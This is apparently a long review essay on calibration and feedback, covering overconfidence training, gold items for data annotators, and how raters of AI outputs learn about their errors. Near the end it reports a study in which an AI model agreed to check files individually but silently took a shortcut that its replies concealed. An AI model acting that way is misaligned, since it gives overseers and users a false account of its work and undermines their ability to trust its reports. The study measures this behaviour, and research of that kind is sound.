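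The researchers had apparently tried so hard not to be overconfident that they overcorrected. *The Psychology of Confidence*, Perceptronics' final report on a research project for the US Navy, describes this as a technical correction and argues that people would have to change how they think, and not just the numbers they give, to become more sensitive to what they know. It also says that the researchers were no more sensitive to difficulty than untrained people, but the figures in the table contradict this. In the same project, explaining calibration to people at length without showing them their own results made no difference.

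### Feedback about the judge and information about the task

Stone and Opel tested whether improving calibration takes a different kind of training from improving discrimination. In their experiment, 84 students with little knowledge of art looked at 100 slides of artworks and estimated the chance that each came from the later of two periods. One group then received performance feedback, consisting of a calibration graph and a few minutes of individual advice. A second group heard a half-hour lecture on the characteristics of each period. A third group did an unrelated task. Everyone then judged 100 new slides.

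| | Performance feedback | Art history lecture | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfidence on hard slides | 19 → 11 points | 18 → 18 points | 19 → 17 points |
| Overconfidence on easy slides | 4 → −2 points | 4 → 11 points | 5 → 2 points |
| Resolution on hard slides | 0.048 → 0.039 | 0.054 → 0.092 | 0.055 → 0.056 |
| Resolution on easy slides | 0.106 → 0.116 | 0.109 → 0.141 | 0.112 → 0.135 |

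Performance feedback reduced overconfidence but left resolution roughly unchanged. The lecture greatly improved resolution on the hard slides, where students' accuracy rose from 57% to 71%. On the easy slides, its effect was hard to distinguish from the improvement in the group that got no help. The lecture also made students more overconfident about the easy slides, because their confidence rose by about 14 points and their accuracy by only 7. Stone and Opel think the lecturer presented the characteristics as if they were firm rules, so the students reasonably supposed they now knew most of the answers.

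This is good evidence that learning about a subject doesn't teach people how much to trust their own judgment. It is weaker evidence that the calibration graph itself helped, because the experimenters also advised students to avoid extreme probabilities when appropriate. Those students rarely said 0% or 100% afterwards, but the advice alone might have had much the same effect.

### Outcome feedback on inflation forecasts

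Niu and Harvey ran two experiments on inflation that included a group who simply learned the right answers, which Stone and Opel's study lacked. In the first experiment, people saw ten years of inflation figures for each of 20 unnamed countries, forecast the next year's figure, and estimated the chance that their forecast was within 20% of the actual figure. Half of them learned the actual figure after each of the first ten countries, and nobody received feedback on the last ten.

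People generally overestimated future inflation, and feedback cut this error almost in half. People who received feedback were also about 9 percentage points less overconfident than those who didn't. Both benefits lasted through the second set of countries, so feedback had taught people something, not just made them try harder while they knew they would see the answer. However, the second set came right after the first, and nobody knows whether the benefits would have lasted a week.

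Feedback reduced the forecasts' tendency to be too high but made them more scattered, so they were no more accurate overall. Niu and Harvey suspect that seeing the outcomes made people more aware of how much inflation varies, and that people then added similar variation to their own forecasts. Someone relying on a single forecaster would gain nothing from the feedback. The added scatter matters less to a central bank that averages hundreds of forecasts, because averaging removes most of the scatter but not a shared bias.

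The improvement in confidence also looks like a uniform shift in the numbers people gave, since feedback lowered overconfidence by the same amount for easy-to-forecast and hard-to-forecast countries. Even after feedback, the average Brier score for people's confidence was about 0.30, which is worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by saying 50% every time, as Judge C did.

In the second experiment, with 388 people, feedback after every fifth country worked as well as feedback after every one. This suggests that people learned a fact, such as "I guess too high," rather than practiced a skill. They may also have learned a fact about one particular year, because inflation fell in 14 of the 20 countries. Niu and Harvey doubt this, since forecasts did not drift downwards as feedback accumulated. But if people can learn this from two pieces of feedback, their forecasts might not drift gradually.

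### Chasing noise

Outcome feedback can make people's judgments worse. In a 1973 experiment by Hammond, Summers and Deane, people had to learn how several cues related to an uncertain outcome. Those who saw the correct answer after each case did worse than those who didn't see it (cited in Sieck and Arkes, 2005, *The Recalcitrance of Overconfidence and its Contribution to Decision Aid Neglect*).

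Outcome feedback can lower accuracy by leading people to abandon a good rule after it fails. Suppose a rule predicts the outcome correctly 70% of the time, and someone follows it after each success but predicts the opposite after each failure. They follow the rule in 70% of cases, with a 70% chance of being right, and go against it in the other 30%, with a 30% chance of being right. Their overall accuracy is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3, or 58%. If they had never seen an outcome, they would have followed the rule every time and been right in 70% of cases.

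This behavior fits Brehmer's view that people look for rules that always work. In 1965 Todd and Hammond offered another explanation, that an outcome doesn't tell people what to change, as with the teacher whose grade forecast was too high. Niu and Harvey favor this explanation because people learn faster when the cues are forecasts from several advisers. The outcome then shows whose advice was closest, even though it is just as noisy.

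Confidence may be hard to calibrate for a separate reason. Sieck has proposed that people judge a case by recalling the first few similar ones that come to mind. If so, a doctor who has seen 10,000 patients still bases each estimate on a handful of them, which is too few to tell a probability of 70% from one of 90%. More experience would barely increase the number of patients the doctor recalls for each estimate.

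Yet outcome feedback sometimes reduces overconfidence. In the experiments Niu and Harvey reviewed, it generally helped when all the questions concerned one subject, such as which of two causes of death is more common, and did not help when the questions were unrelated. This agrees with Keren's view that people learn calibration from related cases. Stone and Opel add that outcomes help if they give people an accurate idea of how they are doing overall. In one experiment they describe, people first answered five questions that looked easy but were hard. Those who learned the answers were so surprised that they became slightly underconfident on the next 30 questions. In another, people who received feedback on a vocabulary test became more overconfident, presumably because they thought they were doing better than they were.

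### Comparing outcomes with summaries

Benson and Önkal (1992) compared different kinds of feedback by having people forecast the winners of 55 college football games a week for four weeks. One group received a list of its previous forecasts along with the scores of the games. Its average overconfidence fell, but its calibration and Brier scores got worse. Performance feedback on calibration improved calibration, but performance feedback on resolution improved nothing. The resolution result makes sense, because the feedback told people how well they picked winners but gave them no information about which teams would win.

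Summaries can do more than lower confidence overall. Bolger and Önkal-Atay (2004), in *The effects of feedback on judgmental interval predictions*, had people give ranges for the future values of different series of numbers. The ranges were too narrow at first and much better after feedback. People seem to have learned to judge how noisy each series was, since they did not simply make every range very wide. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's training failed to produce this kind of sensitivity. One reason may be that people can see noise on a chart, but the wording of a general-knowledge question doesn't show how hard it is.

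In *Using a rolling training approach to improve judgmental extrapolations elicited from forecasters*, Petropoulos, Goodwin and Fildes showed 105 engineering students in Athens a separate bar for each of their forecast errors. An average can hide such errors, since a forecaster who is too low every summer and too high every winter may have an average error of zero. The students forecast a year of quarterly figures, saw the outcomes and their errors, and repeated this twice more before making a final forecast for the same series. For other series, they made only the final forecast, with the same past data in front of them.

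Final forecasts were 3.8% more accurate with this rolling feedback. Students who saw whether each forecast had been too high or too low improved by 4.9%. Those who saw only the size of their errors improved by 3.9%, but that difference from unaided forecasting could be due to chance. On seasonal series, showing errors without their direction seemed to make forecasts less accurate, though this could also be due to chance. All the students who received feedback saw both the outcomes and their errors, so the experiment can't show what the error bars added. It also can't show whether the improvement transfers to other series, because students practiced on the same series they forecast at the end.

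### Overconfidence that resisted feedback

Sieck and Arkes wanted to know whether overconfidence leads people to ignore useful statistical advice, so they first needed a way to reduce it. They asked students to play lawyers and judge whether potential jurors would favor letting terminally ill people end their lives. The jurors were real survey respondents, described by five facts such as their age and how often they attended religious services. Many of the students could click a button to see the prediction of an equation that was right about 74% of the time.

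In the first experiment, some students learned the right answer after each of 120 judgments. On the next 60, those without the equation were overconfident by 13 points, compared with 15 for similar students who had received no feedback, a difference well within chance. Sieck and Arkes also asked students afterwards how often they had been right when they disagreed with the equation, and here feedback did lower their answers. Students guessed 49% if they had received it and 61% if they had not, though both groups had been right only about a quarter of the time. The outcomes seem to have affected students' general opinion of their judgment but not how sure they felt about each juror, much as Kahneman remained confident about individual candidates despite the statistics.

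In the second experiment, some students saw a bar graph comparing their average confidence with their accuracy, and had to say whether it showed overconfidence. This did not help either. Students in this experiment were initially overconfident by only about 7 points, which left less room for improvement. Sieck and Arkes suggest that some students dismissed the graph as the result of an unusually tricky set of jurors.

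The third experiment made the graph harder to ignore. Students had to enter from memory their average confidence, their accuracy, and how far and in which direction they should adjust their confidence. The computer would not continue until every entry was correct. Overconfidence then fell from 10 points to 6.

But the students' average confidence was 74% with or without this feedback. The feedback helped mainly by persuading them to take the equation's advice. Those who received it looked at the equation in 68% of cases instead of 48%, and their accuracy rose from 64% to 68%, which narrowed the gap. In a separate check without the equation, the same feedback lowered average confidence from 75% to 71%, but accuracy was only 56% to 58%, so even the strongest feedback left students overconfident by about 13 points.

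### A calibration course for intelligence analysts

Commercial courses now combine many of these methods. Kelly and Mandel, in *The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments*, tested 70 Canadian analysts before and after a three-to-four-hour course. The analysts took a series of calibration tests with feedback on each, and learned techniques such as assuming an answer is wrong and thinking of reasons why.

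Kelly and Mandel's own tests used two formats. In one, analysts gave ranges that they were 90% sure contained a city's population. Their ranges were much too narrow before the course and considerably better after it. In the other, they judged whether one city was larger than another and said how sure they were. They were underconfident on these questions before the course and more so after it. Like the Zierikzee experiment, these tests had no control group, but practice alone would not obviously improve one kind of judgment and worsen the other.

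The course would have looked very effective if analysts had been tested only in the first format, and harmful if they had been tested only in the second. Kelly and Mandel conclude that it mainly made analysts less confident, whether or not they had been overconfident. If it had made them better at monitoring what they knew, those who gained most in one format should also have tended to gain in the other, but the two changes were unrelated. Their caution did carry over from a course on many subjects to tests that covered only city populations.

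This concern applies to the Canadian analysts whom Mandel and Barnes studied. They were already underconfident, so a course that made them more cautious would make their forecasts worse. An agency should find out whether its analysts are overconfident or underconfident before it buys the course. Kadane and Lichtenstein, whose theorem concerned when a consistent judge should expect to be calibrated, went further and suggested that training people in calibration may be a mistake.

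Longer studies are more encouraging but harder to interpret. *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* (Moore, Swift and Minster, 2017) studied forecasters over several years, whereas most earlier research on remedies for overconfidence had used short laboratory sessions. According to Kelly and Mandel, training that included performance feedback was associated with lower overconfidence in that competition. *Developing expert political judgment*, an analysis of similar tournaments, found that practice contributed to accuracy largely independently of forecasters' cognitive ability. However, the brief training in those tournaments had several components, and the researchers left the question of which ones mattered to future work.

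### Physicians and journal reviewers

More accurate probability estimates may not change what professionals do. Poses, Cebul and Wigton (1995), in *You Can Lead a Horse to Water*, trained doctors who greatly overestimated the chance of strep in patients with sore throats. The doctors' estimates improved, but their decisions about antibiotics did not change accordingly, possibly because their thresholds for treatment were low. A doctor who treats whenever the chance of strep is above 10% will prescribe the same drug at 20% as at 60%. By contrast, Sieck and Arkes's students changed their behavior but not their stated confidence. A trial that measures only probabilities or only decisions could therefore miss some of the effects of feedback.

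More recent trials with medical professionals don't settle whether feedback improves their calibration. The trial with Dutch interns couldn't separate better calibration from better accuracy. Kelly and Mandel list Doussau and colleagues' 2023 study of predictions about cancer trial results as an exception to the usual finding that performance feedback improves calibration.

Journal reviewers rarely find out whether they judged a paper correctly, so an editor's opinion is often the only feedback available. *Effect of Written Feedback by Editors on Quality of Reviews* (Callaham, Knopp and Gallagher, 2002) reports two randomized trials at a medical journal. In the first, reviewers with poor ratings received brief comments from editors on the quality of their reviews. In the second, average reviewers received fuller and more supportive comments. Neither group later earned better ratings than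 reviewers who received no such comments, and the poorly rated reviewers may have done slightly worse.

Editors supplied both the feedback and the ratings, so a reviewer who got better at spotting false results, but no better at writing reviews that editors liked, would have shown no improvement. The reviewers also gave no probabilities, so the trials could not measure calibration. The reviewers learned only what an editor thought of their reviews, so the trials don't show whether they would have learned more from finding out which papers' results held up.

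## Accuracy feedback for crowdworkers and expert annotators

A company that pays people to label data can often get the right answers for a small share of the items, whereas journal editors seldom know which papers' results will hold up. The company can mix these items, called gold items, in with the ordinary work and compare each worker's answers with the right ones. It can then give workers outcome feedback within seconds and, once they have done enough gold items, performance feedback on their calibration. Some projects give no feedback and use gold items only to decide whose work to keep.

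### Where the right answers come from

Many projects get their gold answers from experts. In *Ensuring quality in crowdsourced search relevance evaluation*, Le, Edmonds and colleagues (2010) had workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, judge whether products matched a shopper's search. (A phone case doesn't match a search for "iPhone.") The retailer's experts had already judged the gold items. Each worker had to get through 20 gold items before earning anything, and then saw five more for every 20 ordinary items. After a mistake, the worker saw the correct answer and the reason for it. The system warned workers who made too many mistakes, and then blocked them.

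Experts are expensive, so some researchers instead use answers that earlier workers agreed on. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) took its four test questions from items with very high annotator agreement.

*Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to choose golden questions for AI preference data, where a question often has no clearly correct answer. A reward model estimates the probability that people will prefer the first of two replies, and the company picks the pairs for which this probability is furthest from 50%. In most of the six datasets checked, the model's prediction matched the human label for more than 90% of the tenth of pairs with the most extreme probabilities. Experts could then remove any bad pairs from the selection.

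Liu and colleagues also ran an experiment with 90 workers that compared gold items disguised as ordinary work against obvious checks, such as an instruction to select the first option. The disguised items better separated workers who did well on the rest of the task from those who did badly.

### Removing workers and teaching them

*Reference-Free Image Quality Assessment for Virtual Try-On via Human Feedback* (2026) used gold items only to exclude workers. Each worker's 50 tasks included five with unambiguous answers, and the researchers excluded everyone who failed them. They also excluded workers who gave the same response to more than 80% of tasks or disagreed with the majority more than 60% of the time. These rules cut about 1.15 million annotations to 480,000. The researchers then dropped the questionnaires on which workers agreed least, which raised average agreement from 0.286 to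 0.550 (where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect) without making any worker better at the task.

Other projects test workers before hiring them. *RiskCueBench* (2026) kept only workers whose category labels agreed with the experts' consensus more than 98% of the time on 50 videos. *SafeTutors* (2026) first taught people with worked examples, a trial round of 15 or 30 items and a discussion of disagreements, then required 80% agreement with gold answers on the trial round. Tests this short let many weaker workers through. A worker whose true agreement rate is 70% has about a 16% chance of reaching 80% on 30 items and about a 30% chance on 15.

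In *MultiWorldBench* (2026), annotators completed 30 practice items and reviewed their mistakes before starting. The researchers then inspected a fifth of each batch and reassigned the whole batch to another annotator if more than 10% of the inspected labels were wrong. Reassigning a batch corrects the labels, but the first annotator learns from it only if someone explains the mistakes. Feedback after the practice period may matter, because Barrett and Sherman (2025) found in *Improving ML Training Data with Gold-Standard Quality Metrics* that initial practice may not be enough to minimize annotators' errors.

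### Assessments, worked examples and gold items

In *Shepherding the Crowd Yields Better Work*, Dow, Kulkarni and colleagues (2012) asked Mechanical Turk workers to review six products they owned. One group got no feedback, a second rated its own reviews against a checklist, and a third received ratings and comments from a researcher while working on the next review. On a nine-point scale, the average review scored 5.7 with no feedback, 6.4 with self-assessment and 6.0 with the researcher's feedback. Self-assessment raised scores by roughly half a standard deviation, and the researcher's feedback raised them by roughly a quarter.

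These results may overstate the benefits of self-assessment and feedback. The analysis covers 49 of the 67 workers who entered the no-feedback group but only 20 of the 67 who entered the self-assessment group. Of the workers left out, some had plagiarized, some had missed their assessments because they took breaks, and others had dropped out, perhaps to avoid the extra effort. The person who scored the reviews did so without knowing which group they came from, but had also written the feedback. When Dow and colleagues had several hundred other workers score the reviews, they found no significant difference between the groups.

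Self-assessment did not make workers good judges of their own reviews. They rated their reviews 7.9 on average, 1.8 points above the expert's score, and their ratings correlated at only 0.20 with the expert's. If the improvement was real, these workers wrote better reviews without learning how good they were.

*Toward a Learning Science for Complex Crowdsourcing Tasks* (Doroudi, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) compared gold items with other kinds of training. Workers answered questions that each took several web searches. Between 362 and 397 people started in each group, and everyone who stayed got the same five test questions.

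| Training | Test answers correct | Starters who finished | Average pay for training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 38% | $0.00 |
| Answering two extra questions | 54% | 19% | $2.43 |
| Two gold items (answer, then see an expert's solution) | 51% | 19% | $2.44 |
| Reading two expert solutions | 61% | 39% | $0.20 |
| Checking two other workers' solutions | 55% | 29% | $1.00 |

Workers trained on gold items did no better than those who practiced without seeing answers, even though only half as many finished as in the untrained group and those who stayed were probably keener. Reading the same expert solutions without first attempting the questions worked best and cost very little. Doroudi and colleagues examined workers' wrong answers to see why gold items helped less. Workers who had done gold items were the least likely to submit an intermediate result, which was a common mistake. They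 seem to have noticed what they did wrong and ignored the rest of the solution. Some who got the gold items right may also have concluded that they could relax.

In a second experiment, checking other workers' solutions was as effective as reading expert ones, provided that the second solution checked was long. The first experiment had suggested that it made little difference whether the solution a worker checked was correct. This is plausible when people are learning how to search, but unlikely when they are learning which label is right.

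### The mix of answers among gold items

Le and colleagues tested how the mix of gold answers affects workers' accuracy. They randomly divided 255 workers among five versions of a job in which about 83% of the search results did not match the query. The share of gold items with the answer "not matching" ranged from 8% to 84% across the versions. Workers' average accuracy rose from 69% to 79% as the mix of gold items approached the real mix, but it stayed below the roughly 83% that a worker would have scored by answering "not matching" every time.

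Majority votes, by contrast, were most accurate, at 87.7%, when "matching" and "not matching" were about equally common among the gold items, compared with 85% when the gold items resembled the real mix. The difference is small, and only 25 and 17 workers passed the training in those two versions, but the result makes sense. Workers who learn that most answers are "not matching" will lean that way whenever they are unsure. This makes each worker more accurate, but they all miss the same rare matches, so a majority vote doesn't correct those mistakes.

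Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, found something similar in a field experiment with 290 people on DiagnosUs, where users compete for small prizes by labeling medical images. The task was to spot blasts (cancerous white blood cells). A third of the images were gold items, which had answers from three specialists at a university hospital. People received feedback only on the gold items. Blasts made up 20% of the unlabeled images in every group, but their share of the gold items was 20% or 50%, depending on the group.

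When blasts made up 20% of the gold items, the average person missed 35% to 40% of the blasts and raised a false alarm on 10% to 15% of the healthy cells. When they made up 50%, people missed fewer blasts but raised more false alarms. A hospital might well prefer the second result, since missing a cancer is usually worse than checking a healthy cell twice. But it relies on giving people a false impression of how common blasts are. In Hogarth's terms, the company deliberately makes the learning environment a little wicked, and people who state probabilities may then overestimate them.

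### Matching faces

Feedback on single cases has produced clearer gains in face matching, where people decide whether two photographs show the same stranger. In *Feedback training for facial image comparison*, White, Kemp and colleagues (2014) gave 84 students 40 pairs of photographs and told half the students after each answer whether they were right. Accuracy in that half rose from 82% on the first eight pairs to 92% on the last eight, while the others stayed at 85%. On the last eight pairs, the groups differed by about 0.6 standard deviations.

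The second experiment tested whether the skill carried over to new faces. From 1,440 students, White and colleagues picked 56 who were very good at the task and 56 who were poor. Half of each group received feedback on 168 pairs, and then everyone judged pairs of photographs of unfamiliar British public figures without feedback. These photographs varied far more in lighting, angle and expression. Feedback improved the poor matchers' performance by about 0.9 standard deviations, bringing them close to the good matchers, who did not benefit from it. The photographs may not have contained enough information for anyone to do much better.

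In the first experiment, White and colleagues also asked students to rate their confidence from 1 to 100. Students without feedback were right 86% of the time but their confidence averaged only about 75, so they were underconfident if their ratings can be read as probabilities. Feedback made students more confident when they were right, which was an improvement for this group.

In another set of face-matching studies, feedback kept accuracy from declining over a long session but did not raise it above its starting level. White and colleagues kept the faces on the screen during feedback, which let people look again for what they had missed and may help explain their better results.

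People who match faces for a living rarely find out when they are wrong. In *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching* (White, Kemp and colleagues, 2014), passport officers accepted 14% of the fraudulent photographs they compared with a person standing in front of them, and they did no better than students. When Towler, Kemp and colleagues (2019) reviewed professional courses in *Do professional facial image comparison training courses work?*, nobody had tested whether the courses improved accuracy. More targeted teaching does seem to help. In *Diagnostic Feature Training Improves Face Matching Accuracy*, Towler, Keshwa and colleagues (2021) identified the facial features that high-performing examiners use and told novices to concentrate on them.

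### Verified cases for medical image readers

Radiologists and pathologists could get feedback on verified cases during ordinary work. White and colleagues note that airport security staff already get similar feedback from software that inserts images of fictional threats into the X-rays they screen. A hospital could do the same with old scans whose diagnosis is known from a biopsy or years of follow-up. It would need to include scans of healthy patients so that the feedback isn't selective, and it should explain each diagnosis, which seemed to help the Dutch interns.

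It is less clear that the benefits would reach daily practice. Even White and colleagues, who used new faces, tested people straight after training. A convincing trial would give verified cases to a random half of a department's readers, then compare both groups' ordinary readings with patients' outcomes. Readers would also have to give probabilities, so that the trial could measure calibration as well as accuracy.

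### Feedback on stated confidence

Half of the people in Epping and colleagues' experiment moved a slider to show how likely each image was to be a blast. After each gold item, they saw the right answer and a score based on the squared error, as in the Brier score. No group gave probabilities without this feedback, so the experiment can't show how much the feedback improved calibration. Even with it, plenty of error remained for the researchers to correct afterwards.

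They corrected it by using each person's gold items to fit a formula that turns a stated probability p into a better one, q:

log(q/(1 − q)) = α × log(p/(1 − p)) + β

An α below 1 pulls extreme probabilities toward the middle, and β shifts them all up or down. For example, when α is 0.47 and β is 0, Judge B's 95% becomes 80% and B's 5% becomes 20%.

Correcting each person's probabilities increased the share of blasts they missed to nearly 60%, counting any probability above 50% as a "yes." This was probably because blasts were rare and most people were not very good at spotting them, so a well-calibrated probability seldom exceeded 50%. Averages of nine people's corrected probabilities were also too low. In one example, about three quarters of the images with an average between 29% and 43% were blasts. When the researchers refitted the formula to the averages, the crowd missed only about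 9% of blasts and had false alarms on about 3% of healthy cells. Crowds of nine who had answered only yes or no missed 28% of blasts. So a company can get well-calibrated labels from poorly calibrated people if it asks for probabilities and has gold items to correct them with.

In *Fooling the Mind Twice*, Hashmi, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) had 110 Mechanical Turk workers judge whether videos were real or deepfakes. The workers learned the truth after each answer and later judged the same videos again. Accuracy rose from 63% to 68% on one set of 40 videos and from 60% to 68% on another. These are small gains for people who had already seen every answer, and memory could explain them. No group judged the videos twice without feedback. At the end, the workers' confidence was about 12 points higher than their accuracy on both sets, but they gave only a single overall rating, so we can't tell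 whether feedback had reduced their overconfidence.

Practice can raise annotators' confidence without their being shown any right answers. In *How Annotation Trains Annotators*, Markiewicz, Bajcar and colleagues (2026) followed 25 people for four weeks as they looked for techniques of social influence, such as flattery, in written dialogues. Each annotator labeled 30 dialogues, then about 174 others, and then the original 30 again. Their average certainty rose from 3.67 to 3.92 on a five-point scale, but agreement between annotators hardly changed (0.319 to 0.327).

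Some of this confidence may have been justified. Language models trained on the second set of labels did slightly better than models trained on the first, and the psychologists and communication experts agreed with one another slightly more. But without gold answers, neither the annotators nor the researchers could check how much confidence was justified. The result also differs from the short experiments in which people without feedback underestimated themselves, perhaps because the annotators became faster and more familiar with the task over four weeks, which felt like growing skill.

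*Improving annotator selection in Active Learning* (2025) reports that several studies found annotators' confidence ratings usually reliable. It adds that unskilled annotators tend to overrate themselves. If so, a company that gives more weight to confident answers will favor some of its worst workers, unless it checks their confidence against their accuracy on questions with known answers.

### How many gold items it takes

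Suppose a rater reports 90% confidence but is right 80% of the time. On n gold items, luck will typically move the rater's measured accuracy by √(0.8 × 0.2/n), or 0.4/√n, which is its standard error. Researchers usually want a gap of at least two standard errors before they rule out luck. For a 10-point gap, this takes 64 gold items. If one item in ten is gold, the rater must label 640 items.

| Rater says | Rater is right | Gold items needed | Labels if 1 in 10 is gold | Labels if 1 in 3 is gold |
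|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 80% | 29 | 290 | 87 |
| 90% | 80% | 64 | 640 | 192 |
| 85% | 80% | 256 | 2,560 | 768 |

These figures are minimums. With 64 gold items, the measured gap will fall short of two standard errors about half the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting the problem, the company needs about 130 gold items, or 1,300 labels. If the rater uses several levels of confidence, the company needs a separate set of gold items for each point on the calibration curve.

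Few annotators do that much work on one project. Markiewicz and colleagues' annotators took about six minutes per dialogue, so 640 labels would have taken each of them about 64 hours. They labeled about 205 dialogues each, and if one in ten had been a gold item, each annotator would have seen only about 20. With five gold items, as in the virtual try-on project, a rater who is right 80% of the time has a one-in-three chance of a perfect score. A company can detect a bias that its raters share much sooner by pooling their answers, but an individual rater can't learn from the pooled figure how far to trust their own judgment.

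### How gold items go wrong

Some gold answers are wrong, and a worker who trusts the feedback will learn the error. Strict tests make this worse. If just one of *RiskCueBench*'s 50 test videos had a wrong answer and each video had one label, a worker who judged every video correctly would score exactly 98% and fail, while one who shared the experts' mistake would pass. Workers could report such errors if they had someone to tell. In *A Longitudinal Study on Different Annotator Feedback Loops in Complex RAG Tasks* (2025), the researchers met weekly with their in-house annotators, whose comments helped them improve the instructions. The external annotators, whom the researchers could not contact directly, never gave them any feedback on the training materials.

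Gold items are also often too easy. Liu and colleagues have good reason to choose items with certain answers, because a company can't fairly dismiss someone over a question that divides experts. But suppose a rater gets 98% of the gold items right and 75% of the ordinary ones. A rater who hears only about the gold items could reasonably feel about 98% sure of every answer, which is 23 points too confident on most of the work. The company wouldn't notice, since it checks raters only on the same easy items. Gold items for teaching calibration need to be as hard as the ordinary work, but the answers to hard items are the most difficult to establish.

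Workers can also learn to recognize gold items, then answer those carefully and the rest carelessly. Le and colleagues warn that workers who return to a job learn the gold answers by seeing them repeatedly, so they used new gold items for their experiment. Liu and colleagues recommend using between a few dozen and a hundred gold items, because workers can more easily exploit a small set. Teaching workers with gold items makes the items harder to keep secret, because every correction reveals that an item was gold. A company that uses them only to decide which workers to remove can keep them secret for longer.

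When the gold answer is a consensus, workers learn to agree with one another, which does not always make them right. In *You Never Know a Person, You Only Know Their Defenses* (2025), two annotators labeled psychological defense mechanisms in conversations and met after each practice round to discuss their disagreements. Their agreement rose from 0.496 to 0.667 over four rounds, and they then settled the remaining disagreements together to produce the gold answers. They may have come to understand the categories better or only learned each other's habits. Comparing labels with a separate set of answers is more informative. *The GDN-CC Dataset* (2026) reports that after a meeting about difficult cases, annotators' median accuracy rose from 63% to 77%, but their mean accuracy rose only from 64% to 66%. There were only five annotators and no comparison group.

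Asking more people does not help when most of them make the same mistake. Epping and colleagues reanalyzed an experiment in which students looked for blasts among cells, 90% of which were healthy. The average student missed 51% of the blasts, and majority votes missed even more. If each person has a 40% chance of getting an item right, a majority of seven independent people is right 29% of the time. A company that used the majority's answer as the gold answer for such an item would usually be telling the workers who got it right that they were wrong.

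## What raters of AI outputs learn about their own errors

Gold items cover only a small part of a rater's work. For the rest, raters depend on what their employer tells them. They describe getting scores, trivial corrections, unexplained suspensions and sometimes no response at all, and little of this shows whether a rating was right.

### What raters hear after they rate

*Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a study by the nonprofit TechEquity and the labor union Communications Workers of America, draws on a survey of 160 American data workers and 15 interviews. Only 14% of respondents were completely clear on the standards they had to meet to stay in good standing. Some never heard why a reviewer had rejected their work. One worker received a weekly rating based on quality-control tasks, but said the training covered only the simplest tasks. Another said the employer expected 97% accuracy,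 although the instructions did not cover many of the AI responses workers had to rate.

About 31% of respondents had been suspended, sometimes without an explanation. One was locked out for three months before a manager restored the account, and concluded that an automated system had flagged it for no good reason. People with grievances may be more likely to answer a union's survey, so its percentages could be too high. Even when a suspension is justified, the rater learns only that something was wrong, not which ratings were at fault.

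Companies also remove people for reasons unrelated to accuracy. Cox reports that several of OpenAI's contractors lost their jobs for using AI to do the work. *I Work in Hollywood*, an essay by a television writer who took 20 AI-training contracts in eight months, describes a colleague who lost his place after Covid kept him from working the minimum hours.

The writer also describes a video-captioning project on which reviewers graded everyone's work from 1 to 5. Workers did not see their grades for the first few weeks. When managers revealed them, most people were getting about a 2. In comments with the grades, reviewers asked for changes such as "maroon" in place of "red." Managers recruited new reviewers from the workers with the best grades, so people became reviewers by satisfying earlier reviewers.

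Many projects end before a rater can build up a useful record. The writer's first contract, grading chatbot conversations, was supposed to last two months at 20 hours a week but ended after two weeks of about 10 hours each. 凤凰网 describes another worker, Katya, whose project stopped two days after she joined. Nobody had told her whose AI she was training or what the project was for.

Raters can't easily see what their scores lead to. *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)* quotes a Guardian report in which Google describes these scores as one of many aggregated data points that help it measure how well its systems work.

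### When the truth arrives

How much a company could tell its raters depends on what they are judging.

| What the rater judges | When the truth arrives | What the company could show the rater |
|---|---|---|
| Whether code works | Within seconds or minutes, if someone has written good tests | The test results |
| Whether an AI system followed a procedure | At once, in a log of its actions | The log |
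| A forecast | Days to years later | The outcome, if the rater still works there |
| Advice about health, money or shopping | Weeks to years later, and to the user | A follow-up with the user, whose own choices also affect the result |
| Research ideas or policy analysis | Years later or never, and experts may disagree about what would settle it | Other experts' opinions |
| Which tone or style the rater likes | Never | Other people's preferences |

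Raters can check their judgments most easily on code because they can run tests, though a program can pass every test and still fail on something nobody tested. In fields without such tests, criteria written by professionals can help raters agree on a score, but somebody still has to find out whether work that meets the criteria succeeds.

Many ratings combine several of these judgments. A rater can look up whether a chatbot gave the correct dose of a drug, but has to guess whether the patient will follow the advice. Cox reports that OpenAI tells its contractors in a guide that an excellent response should show an understanding of the user's intent. Users know whether a contractor has summarized their request correctly, so OpenAI could check the summaries by asking a sample of users who had agreed to help. It could do this even when the effects of the advice are years away.

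Raters also need a way to express doubt. According to CWA, Google used to encourage raters to skip specialized material they lacked the expertise to judge, but in late 2024 it began encouraging them to rate the parts they understood. Skipping a task is a crude way to express low confidence, and under the newer policy, a guess by a rater who lacks the relevant expertise can look just like an expert's judgment.

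### Errors that researchers could measure

Raters can be badly wrong even when the truth is already on record. Shin (2026), in *The Compliance Gap*, studied AI systems that agreed to follow a procedure and then did not. In one test, the user asked for each of 50 files to be checked individually. One model, Claude Sonnet 4, agreed but then took a shortcut in all ten sessions. The shortcut was visible in the log of the model's actions but not in its replies.

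Nine volunteers without special expertise read only the text from 29 matched pairs of sessions and judged whether compliance was genuine, partial or false. Their agreement was only slightly better than chance (0.13). The model had followed the procedure in 15 cases, but the majority of raters recognized none of them.

Getting none of 15 right is worse than guessing, because picking one of the three answers at random would get about five right and would miss all 15 only about once in 440 attempts. The raters probably leaned the same way, perhaps because they had become suspicious of everything they read. A rater who called every session false would also get none of the compliant sessions right while doing well on the false ones, so the result shows a serious shared error but doesn't measure how well people can tell the two kinds of session apart.

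Shin uses a theorem from information theory to argue that nobody can detect the problem reliably from text alone. The theorem implies that a reader can't recover information the text lacks, but it doesn't establish how much information the text contains. Language models that judged the same sessions were right 40% to 53% of the time on average, so there may have been some clues.

A company could show raters the log after each judgment, which would give them outcome feedback within seconds. If the text contains few clues, raters would not get much better at telling genuine compliance from false compliance. But they could learn not to be sure of their judgments, which would improve their calibration without improving their resolution much.

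In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) had 12 experts with teaching experience check an AI judge's scores for 12 teaching videos on ten qualities, such as factual accuracy and pacing. The researchers had secretly changed some of the scores by at least two points on a five-point scale. Experts objected 44% of the time to the 26 planted errors kept for the analysis. They also objected to 10% of the scores that were about right. They caught larger errors more often, objecting to 29% of the two-point errors and 55% of the four-point ones.

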